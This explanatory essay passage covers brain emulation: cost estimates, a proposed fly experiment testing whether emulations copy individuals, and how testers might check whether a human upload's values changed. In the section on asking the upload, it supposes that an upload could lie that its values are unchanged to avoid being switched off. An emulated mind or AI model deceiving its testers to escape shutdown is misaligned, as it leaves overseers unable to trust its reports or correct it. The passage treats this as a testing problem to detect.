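Carboncopies wrote in December 2025 that no brain had a validated working model, not even those with only a few hundred neurons, such as a worm's. It is organising a Brain Emulation Challenge to change this. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) rates twelve landmark simulations and finds that they model connections well but that their behaviour has had limited testing. It says emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions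 of dollars. Muir (2026), in *How far are we from human brain simulation*, also reports that a working copy of a small animal's brain may be only several years away.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists smaller projects costing around $10 million or more, including one that would record and scan 5 to 20 individual insects. Such a project could test whether emulations copy individuals. Researchers could train 20 flies to have different preferences, record them when fed, starved, hot and sleepless, and then scan them. They would fit the emulations using only the recordings made when the flies were fed. If each emulation, when starved, behaved more like its own fly than like any of the others, the method would have carried individual differences into a new condition. Random guessing would match about one fly in 20. The researchers could then remove dopamine or the glia from the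 emulations and see which matches failed.

A good result in flies would be evidence that the method works, and so would support every upload made with it. It would not rule out a fault in one person's scan, or show that the method captures features that affect human choices but not a fly's. The human judgements most in doubt are the ones least like anything an insect does. A trial in mice would tell us more about humans, since researchers could give a mouse and its emulation the same antidepressant, but no one has come close to mapping a whole mouse brain.

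### Asking the upload

An upload can also report whether it has changed, because it remembers the original person's life and can compare its reactions now with the ones it remembers. If the doctor's upload said, "I used to dread taking anyone off a ventilator, and now I feel nothing," the testers should take that seriously, because few faults would produce such a specific complaint by accident.

An upload's assurance that its values haven't changed is much weaker evidence. The upload could be as unaware of a change as the volunteers who couldn't tell citalopram from a placebo. It might also have a reason to lie, if it believed that its makers would switch it off for failing. Psychologists design questionnaires to catch people who exaggerate or answer inconsistently. Testers could also look inside the upload for a mismatch between what it says and how it responds emotionally, such as the missing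 arousal in vmPFC patients, though Linssen and Koene caution that nobody can yet, in general, read meaning from spikes.

A report of change is also ambiguous, because being uploaded would change almost anyone. Linssen and Koene expect an upload's needs, desires and goals to shift when it leaves its body behind, even if the copy is flawless. They suggest giving the first battery of tests immediately after the upload starts, before it has had time to adjust. Early testing would work for a fault that affects the upload from the start, such as a wrong serotonin level. But a wrong plasticity rule would have had almost no effect by then, so testers would have to repeat the battery months later, when they could no longer easily distinguish the fault's effects from the upload's adjustment to its new life.
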